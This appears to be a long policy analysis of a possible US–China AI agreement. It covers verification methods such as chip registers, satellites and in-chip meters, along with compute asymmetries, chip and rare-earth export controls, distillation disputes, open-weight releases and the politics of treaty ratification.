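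| Meters inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Low, with no working prototype | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |
| Secure devices beside chips | Whether a chip's activity matches the declaration | Medium | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Whether the run happened as declared | Protocols exist but need more work | Depends on building a data centre both sides trust | Baker and colleagues |
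| Satellite images | Large sites, in construction or in use | High | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistle-blowers, interviews and spies | Any kind of breach, but unreliably | High | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |

These times assume that governments want the tools and allow the necessary access. "High" means that a method is technically feasible, though it may still be politically infeasible.

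### Finding the chips

A register of advanced chips could work because very few companies make the essential parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Officials could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a declared data centre. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register and use cameras to detect removals.

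The chips already in use are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and could only partly account for the remaining 3.4 million. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Epoch AI's survey of the largest data centres matched only 15% of the 20.2 million chips to specific buildings.

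If every new chip went into a monitored site, inspectors would mainly need to search for hidden chips when the agreement began, and any chips they missed would slowly become obsolete. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models come to need fewer chips. Satellite images reliably reveal, mostly through visible cooling equipment, data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, but smaller sites look much like other buildings.

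A chip could also help to locate itself by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server, unless someone has extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They suggest that the same methods could help to monitor international agreements. A treaty would need stronger security, though, because a government has far more resources for tampering with a chip than most smugglers do.

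### Watching what the chips do

One of the simplest ways to stop known chips from joining a large training run is to restrict the cables between them. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a chip that answers written questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. A pod could still serve customers, but its outside connections would be too slow for it to train a large model with other pods. To check the limit, inspectors would need cameras and visits but no access to code. But the limit would hamper services that handle images or video, and developers might get around it with a new training method.

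To check that a permitted training run happened as declared, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would supply its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and see whether each saved copy produced the next. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might forge records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further tests.

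Security features inside the chips could give the clearest view, because they would log the work each chip did, but they are hard to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in the silicon, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust logs from American chips, and American inspectors would have to trust logs from Huawei chips.

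Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, since both governments could examine a simple sensor and fit it to existing chips. The sensor might record power use or sample data passing between machines. Close monitoring could require one device for every chip, or millions in total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead offers a schematic design for a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record traffic for later checks, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

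Tests so far have mostly involved people who were trying to cooperate. Ansari reports that software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic, but that nobody has systematically tested it against attempts to disguise training. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chip security features to evaluate a model confidentially. Because both sides wanted the evaluation to succeed, it gives little evidence of how the same equipment would withstand a hostile government. Funding has also been very limited, with research on one leading family of secure devices receiving $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

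Employees could help verify compliance without any new hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A treaty could give such employees regular private meetings with inspectors, along with rewards and protection for reporting a breach. A government could still entrust a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and that team could become smaller as AI takes over more of the work.

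### The footprint of one training run

The physical size of a training run determines which of these methods can find it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Finishing it in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 29,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. At that rate, 29,000 would draw 38 megawatts, or roughly 40 with an allowance for cooling.

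Satellites can easily detect a site of that size. But the operations needed for a given capability fall each year to a third of the previous year's number, according to an estimate cited in the draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart add that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as they did the year before. Together, these trends cut the power needed for that capability by a factor of about 4.8 each year.

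| Years from the start | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for 100 days | Power, using the latest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 8 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 0.3 MW |

If both trends hold, the run becomes too small for satellites to detect reliably within a year, and after three years it needs less than a hundredth of the original power. A run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is already too small, because it needs only about 290 H100s and 0.4 megawatts. Inspectors could enforce that ceiling only by tracking nearly every AI chip.

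The most advanced models have become easier to detect over the same period. Ansari notes that the compute used to train them has roughly quadrupled each year. Even with more efficient chips, their power needs would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Verification could therefore cover the most advanced models for some time, but it could not permanently prevent the spread of a fixed level of capability. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

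The technical tools may not be ready in time even for that. By Ansari's figures, if a serious effort to build meters into chips began now, they would be in widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip manufacturing may be spread across more companies, which would make a register much harder to keep.

### What compute does not reveal

The draft treaty's restrictions on research are much harder to verify than its limits on training, because a better training method can exist as a few pages of mathematics, which no satellite or chip register will detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how governments might check such restrictions, and warns that work of this kind could also guide evaders. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its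 chips, and suggest that governments could track where they work. Monitoring those people might expose a large secret laboratory but would probably miss a good idea developed in a university office. It would also put scientists under surveillance, partly for a foreign government's benefit.

Verification that relies on finding large buildings is less effective when training is spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart think that clusters of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors would need to cover fairly small data centres too. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. Distributed training makes verification more expensive and intrusive, but not impossible.

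Existing models are a more basic problem, because inspectors cannot monitor every copy of weights that are already public. Developers can also make an existing model more capable through further training, using much less compute than the original run. Baker and colleagues' methods cover only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and they accept that smaller uses may also be dangerous. If a model's weights are still secret, its developer could keep every copy in a few secure data centres, where inspectors could monitor its use.

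Monitoring compute may not show whether a state is meeting its obligations on military use. A program that recommends targets can run on a handful of chips, and counting them would not reveal whether an officer had examined the evidence before approving a strike. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) criticises current commitments for relying on states to verify their own compliance, and proposes shared monitoring of the compute that armies use to develop AI. It makes this proposal conditional on research showing that limits on compute would reduce military risks. It seems doubtful that they would for small, specialised systems.

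Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with technologies such as AI rather than what they possess. For example, a rule against AI attacks on power grids would not require inspecting laboratories, because a blackout is visible. They acknowledge that the other side would learn of a breach only after the damage was done. It would also have to work out who was responsible.

### Protecting secrets and proving a breach

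The United States and the Soviet Union once found a way to inspect a factory without exposing its secrets. In the early 1980s, during talks on medium-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants. The 1987 treaty instead allowed a sensor at a missile factory's exit, which could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

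Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI. The inspecting government would supply and guard a small cluster of computers, while the inspected government controlled the doors and cables. The developer's model and training records would go in, and only a short result, such as "complies" or "does not comply", would come out. The inspectors could trust the computers, and the developer could be confident that its weights would stay inside. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster would be secure against the intelligence services of both countries.

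If the two sides could not agree on a device, they would have to use cruder methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists two: letting the rival see everything the chips do, or switching them off and letting the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. The first exposes commercial and military secrets, and the second gives up the income from the chips.

Proving a violation would also be difficult, because evidence from spying is often hard to use. A government can spy without its rival's permission, but publishing what its spies found may reveal how they found it and help the rival hide the next breach. If the government publishes only its conclusion, other countries have to take its word. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, almost entirely because it had hidden them before.

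Readings from a device that both governments had examined would be more persuasive. A treaty could also make it a breach to refuse an inspection or disconnect a sensor. Outsiders could confirm a refusal without knowing what was in the building, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspection treats a lack of cooperation in much the same way. A broken power meter could start a crisis, however, so an accusation should come only after steps such as a request for an explanation, a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster.

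### Which duties could be checked, and when

The table applies these findings to the main duties that a treaty might contain.

| Duty | When it could be checked | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the power of new large data centres | Now | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Ban on publishing the weights of models with certain dangerous abilities | Now, once weights appear | Nobody can recall them |
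| Tests before public release | Partly now | Outsiders can test the released model but cannot see its use inside the company |
| Ceiling of about 10²⁶ operations | Partly now with inspectors on site, more reliably in 2–5 years | Better methods make the ceiling obsolete |
| Ceiling of 10²⁴ operations | Later | Requires control of nearly all AI chips |
| Notice of serious incidents | Only afterwards, through victims, leaks or spies | A contained incident may never come to light |
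| Limits on AI research | Perhaps never in full | Ideas leave little physical trace |
| Human control of military decisions | Perhaps never in advance | The evidence is in secret military records |

A duty that nobody can check may still be worth including. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring a deal requires depends on the temptation to cheat, and a state with nothing to gain from cheating needs none. The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches comes close to this case. But a government that believed a decisive lead was possible would be strongly tempted to break a ceiling on training, so its rival would want close inspection from the first day. The methods available by then are registers, visits, cameras, limits on cables and switching chips off. All except registers require the two governments to let each other's inspectors, or inspectors they both trust, into their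 most valuable data centres.

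## Unequal positions, chip controls and linked disputes

If the two governments admitted inspectors to their data centres, the inspectors would count about thirteen American-owned AI chips for every Chinese-owned one. Identical rules would therefore affect the two countries very differently, and each government would want something in return for accepting the rules that burdened it more than the other.

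### Equal rules with unequal effects

A cap on compute can favour either country, depending on what it limits. Combining Stanford's figure for the world's compute with Epoch AI's estimates of who owns it gives about 12.1 million H100-equivalents for the five largest American owners and about 0.9 million for Chinese owners. The table applies four rules, each worded the same for both sides, to these rough figures.

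| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds chips | 12.1 | 0.9 | 13 to 1 |
| Each side may double its stock | 24.2 | 1.8 | 13 to 1 |
| Each side may add 2 million | 14.1 | 2.9 | 5 to 1 |
| Each side may own up to 5 million | 5 | 5 | None |

A freeze would preserve the American lead for as long as the treaty lasted, and that alone would give Beijing enough reason to refuse it. A common ceiling of 5 million would force American companies to switch off more than half their chips while Chinese companies bought more. The third rule looks the most negotiable, because the United States would stay ahead while China caught up slowly.

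A ceiling on the size of a single training run would constrain the leader first. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, xAI could not train another model on the scale of Grok 4, which took about five times as many. DeepSeek could still use 24 times as much compute as it used for DeepSeek-V3.2. American companies would keep one advantage, since their extra chips would let them run more experiments and serve more customers.

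A ban on publishing the weights of capable models would mainly burden Chinese companies, but that burden may shrink. MacCarthy reported in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (July 2026) that Beijing was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, partly for fear that the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks.

American companies have more chips and more unpublished models than Chinese companies do, so inspections would expose more of their secrets. But an accurate count of China's chips would reveal how many Huawei makes and how many Nvidia chips smugglers have brought in, and Washington could use both numbers to tighten its export controls. Beijing would be unlikely to declare smuggled chips without a promise that nobody would prosecute the owners or cut off their suppliers.

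States have accepted unequal limits before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. In return, the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan. The bargain held for more than a decade before Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

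### Chips that China did not take

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. Trump later agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. By 11 May it had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese companies own.

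Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped but did not explain why.

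Beijing had been restricting imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, said around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Even if the 600,000 figure is wrong, Chinese companies seem to have received a small fraction of what Washington approved.

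Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives some of Beijing's reasons. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. The US government also took a share of the revenue, and accepting that could look like accepting American authority over China's supply chain. Chinese chipmakers supplied more than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in their home market in 2025, and an influx of H200s would have taken customers from them. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also attributes the "paucity of orders" to China's wish to build its own chips, although he thinks its chipmakers are "probably many years behind".

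Chinese companies had another source of compute. Until November American rules let them hire time on Nvidia's most advanced processors in foreign data centres, for instance in Malaysia or Thailand, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close that route. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the rule's two main parts:

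- Suppliers need a licence for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves companies with headquarters in China and has more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing power. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain one.
- Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

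By the US government's formula, 12 million units is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, but about five weeks for one of 10²⁴. The stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

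The rule also makes overseas data centres identify their end users, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. A treaty that limited training would need the same information. But Washington is now collecting it without Beijing's consent to hold Chinese companies back. Beijing may well therefore see a later proposal for joint checks on customers as another export control.

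China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but asked it to settle the matter through consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

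TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. A register that tracked each chip from the factory would have to start there, so Beijing would have to tolerate some official role for Taiwan. Beijing might also ask the United States to reduce its support for Taiwan in exchange for limits on AI. Congress would strongly resist such a trade, and putting Taiwan on the agenda could cause the talks to fail.

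### China's hold over rare earths

China can apply pressure of its own through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, lasers and many parts of chipmaking machines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of these metals. By late May a shortage of magnets had stopped production for a week at a Ford plant in Chicago.

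On 9 October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed control over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review exports case by case if they were meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the licensing system it had created in April.

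Chinese controls on magnets can close a factory within weeks, while American controls on chips slow the training of models over years. China can therefore retaliate against a chip restriction quickly and painfully, but each time it does, it gives other countries another reason to open mines and refineries. Each American chip restriction likewise gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Both governments have an interest in trading away controls that will lose their force, though neither can be sure how soon.

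### Learning from the other side's models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a strong "teacher" model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen further. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

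On 8 September, America's NSA, FBI and cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide who is sending the requests.

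Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies may have confused later versions of DeepSeek's models with the first ones. The mistake does not refute the general charge, which Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents partly supports.

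China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, the ministry had already alleged that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, 2026, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*).

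Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said that engineering, algorithms and data also mattered. If the official is right, the United States could slow China considerably by guarding its models better, and would have less need for a treaty to do so.

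American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended the practice and made no commitments, but said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. A treaty could build on this with a narrow duty to close resellers that hide their customers. American companies could check compliance by trying to buy from such resellers. A ban on all distillation would be much harder to enforce and would hurt Chinese companies far more than American ones.

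Washington has also restricted foreign access to the strongest American models. In mid-July its June order still covered Anthropic's Mythos 5 but no longer covered Fable 5. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had earlier refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Beijing has told Chinese users to remove Anthropic's models, alleging that they allow American surveillance. The security agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it unveiled in July, partly on data from Fable 5. Fable 5 was public for only three days in June before the restrictions, so if the agencies are right, brief access was enough to be useful.

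### After the weights are out

Americans disagree about whether using Chinese models is a good deal or a danger. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The full text, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published, describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compare it to the cheap Huawei equipment that spread through American telephone networks and later took years and billions of dollars to remove.

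The chairmen also concede that American companies have good reasons to adopt the models, which are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and find no American open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In September Congress had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). China would now find it very hard to separate an American proposal to ban open weights on safety grounds from this effort to win back customers.

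Moonshot has shown what a company can do about the danger without a treaty. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed about twice as many tasks. But its predecessor had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model is still much better at hacking than the previous one.

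Moonshot released the model on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. During those twelve days it could still have changed or withdrawn the model. Since then, anyone with enough chips has been able to train the missing material back in, and Moonshot cannot stop them.

A treaty could lengthen that interval, for example by requiring developers to wait sixty days between offering a capable model as a service and publishing its weights. During that time, testers from both countries would examine the model and software companies would repair the flaws the model had found. Chinese companies would face a delay but could still publish their weights. MacCarthy proposes a related rule for the American market that would let sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face host foreign open models only if the models had passed agreed safety tests. The sites would be easy to police, but users could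 still download an uncertified model from a server in China.

### Whether to keep the disputes apart

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on concessions on another. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose it for the AI talks, and reject even a swap of better chips for limits on Chinese open-weight models. Chris McGuire wants much tighter chip controls than they do, but agrees that the safety talks should not cover those controls. Keeping the subjects separate lets people who disagree about trade support the same safety talks.

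A Cold War example suggests that tying AI talks to other disputes could backfire. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union conditional on freer emigration. Moscow cancelled its trade agreement with Washington a few weeks later, and the number of Jews it allowed to leave fell, while the separate talks on nuclear arms continued.

The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of how sincere the two sides are in their AI dialogue. The argument for linking an AI safety treaty to disputes such as chip controls is that a government would expect compensation for giving up its lead or its chance to catch up, and a treaty about AI safety alone may contain nothing valuable enough to offer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India did not join at first. China joined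 in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay for substitutes.

At all three summits in 2026, the leaders took a step on AI soon after a dispute over technology.

| Dispute | Next step on AI |
|---|---|
| A White House memorandum accused mainly China-based groups of distillation before the May summit | The leaders agreed in mid-May to open a dialogue |
| The security agencies published their distillation advisory on 8 September | The leaders agreed on regular talks and an incident channel between 23 and 25 September |
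| The Commerce Department restricted chips and remote access on 16 November | Trump announced "minimum guardrails" on 19 November, and Bessent an understanding on military AI the next day |

These dates suggest that a dispute over chips does not always end talks on safety. Bessent said in November that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". But none of the steps required either country to give up anything valuable, so the summits do not show that the two governments could also agree to limits that did.

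The subjects were not as separate as the agenda suggests. According to the Commerce Department, Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue, wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council. Tang reported that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the administration was already limiting chip controls to preserve good relations, and China had conceded nothing on AI in return.

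Trading chips for limits on AI would be difficult. Washington offered H200s for commercial reasons and not in exchange for such limits, but Beijing's response still shows how little it values the chips on American terms. In return for limits, it would presumably want better chips or the machines to make its own. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy and use to overtake the United States. Washington might agree to sell better chips if they reported their location and use, but Beijing objected to the H200 partly because it feared hidden controls of that kind.

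Some benefits would be easier to share because they add little to a rival's strength. American companies could promptly share fixes for flaws that their models find in open-source software, which banks and hospitals in both countries use. The former US officials Kimmel polled were comparatively hopeful about talks on that subject. The two governments could also pool medical research done with AI. Such offers might persuade Beijing to accept a duty to report incidents or test models before release. They would probably not secure a ceiling on training, for which Beijing would expect something closer to an end to the chip controls.

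The United States could not take back chips it had delivered, while China could abandon a limit on training in a day, so Washington would also want to deliver the chips in stages as China complied. Chinese negotiators would want to know who could promise them a lasting supply, because US policy could change. In ten months of 2026, the Trump administration eased the sale of one chip and then restricted the rental of better ones, and senators are seeking the power to review chip licences.

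## Ratification, withdrawal and enforcement

If China agreed to give up large training runs in exchange for a steady supply of chips, the next US president might cancel the deal. The United States, for its part, would be relying on a Chinese leadership that no court or opposition party can hold to its word. Both governments would want to know how firmly the other could bind itself, and what to do if it broke its promise.

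### The American routes

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, to approve what American lawyers call a treaty. The president then decides whether to ratify it.

Most American agreements with other states avoid the two-thirds Senate vote. A president can make an executive agreement alone, as Kennedy did for the Moscow hotline, or ask both houses of Congress for a simple majority, as Nixon did in 1972 for a temporary freeze on missile launchers. Both kinds are still treaties under international law.

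A 1961 statute forbids the government to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty approved by the Senate or an act of Congress. Trump could therefore agree to the incident channel on his own authority, through an executive agreement, but not to a ban on AI that selects targets. It is less clear whether a ceiling on commercial training runs would need congressional approval, but it probably would if it also covered the Pentagon's computers.

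After the Senate approved a treaty, Congress would usually also have to pass a law, because a president needs a statute to punish a company for breaking an international limit. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that applied it to American companies, and the United States was late in declaring its chemical plants to inspectors. Presidents can sometimes interpret an old law broadly instead. In 2023 Biden used a Korean War law to order AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

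A US president can leave a treaty much more easily than join one. George W. Bush withdrew from a treaty on missile defence in 2002, and Trump withdrew from one on medium-range missiles in 2019, both without asking the Senate. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan in order to recognise Beijing, several members of Congress sued him, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. US participation in executive agreements can change with each election. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement on his own authority in 2016. The United States left under Trump in 2020, returned under Biden in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

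Congress can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, though no court has tested that law. It could attach the same condition to an AI treaty. It could also pass a domestic law fining companies that exceed the treaty's limits. A president who withdrew from the treaty could not repeal that law, but could stop enforcing it.

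### How China ratifies

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, a body of about 170 legislators that usually meets every two months, decides whether to ratify important treaties. Under a 1990 law, these include political treaties and any that conflict with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements itself.

The committee votes on what the Communist Party's leaders have already settled, so a treaty that Xi wanted would pass. He could also still be in charge long after Trump leaves office in January 2029, because China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018. Beijing can therefore offer more continuity than Washington, but only for as long as Xi or his successor wants the treaty. The guarantees in China's 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong were to last until 2047, but in 2017 a Chinese Foreign Ministry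 spokesman called the treaty a historical document without "any practical significance".

Ratification can also stall in both countries at once. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, China's legislature has never voted on it, and it is still not in force. Neither country openly tested a nuclear weapon in the quarter-century after signing, so signing may have restrained them anyway. But on-site inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and an AI treaty that stalled in the same way would also go without inspections.

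### Votes in the Senate

Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans in the November midterms, giving their caucus 56 seats in the Congress that meets in January, as Altimari and Lesniewski report in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (2026). A treaty would need eleven Republican votes if the whole Democratic caucus supported it, or 23 Democratic votes if all 44 Republicans followed Trump in supporting it. Thirty-four senators from either party could block it.

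Winning eleven votes from the opposing party is possible. In December 2010, when Obama's party had 58 seats, thirteen Republicans voted for New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

The seventeen senators who have asked for an AI agreement are all Democrats, and they make up about a quarter of the votes a treaty would need. On 23 September, the day before Trump's formal talks with Xi in Washington, Chris Van Hollen and sixteen colleagues urged Trump to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models, and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task with Soviet-American arms control. They also asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" in the letter, which is quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues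 Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

Elizabeth Warren signed that letter. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that on the same day she stood beside Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, while he accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A senator can want both countries to test their models and still want to keep chips from China. But these positions leave little room for a treaty that offers China chips in exchange for restraint.

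Tighter controls have much broader support than a treaty. A bill by the Republican senator Tom Cotton would require advanced chips to report their location, and a House committee approved a similar one by 42 votes to 0. In July Cotton asked the Commerce Department for stricter export controls and wider limits on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that members of both parties at a June hearing were eager to keep the American lead.

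Some Republican senators are open to cooperation with China or to AI oversight. Steve Daines praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively, while insisting that the United States "continue to lead" (IANS, *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*, 2026). Todd Young has pressed the White House for more oversight of AI at home and warned of attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

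Trump's support might bring in the Republicans that a treaty needs, but it could also lose Democratic votes. The Democrat Ron Wyden said during the September summit that Trump was "giving away the store to China". A narrow treaty on incidents would give such critics little to attack, but Cotton and Schumer would both oppose one that relaxed chip controls.

### What voters think

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September with a margin of error of 2.9 points, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, rather than too slowly or at about the right pace (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). That included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under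 half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it.

Distrust of China is a bigger obstacle. By July 2024, polling by America's New Majority Project, which is linked to the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, had found that 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development. After the pollsters raised the prospect of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted the United States to develop AI as fast as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%.

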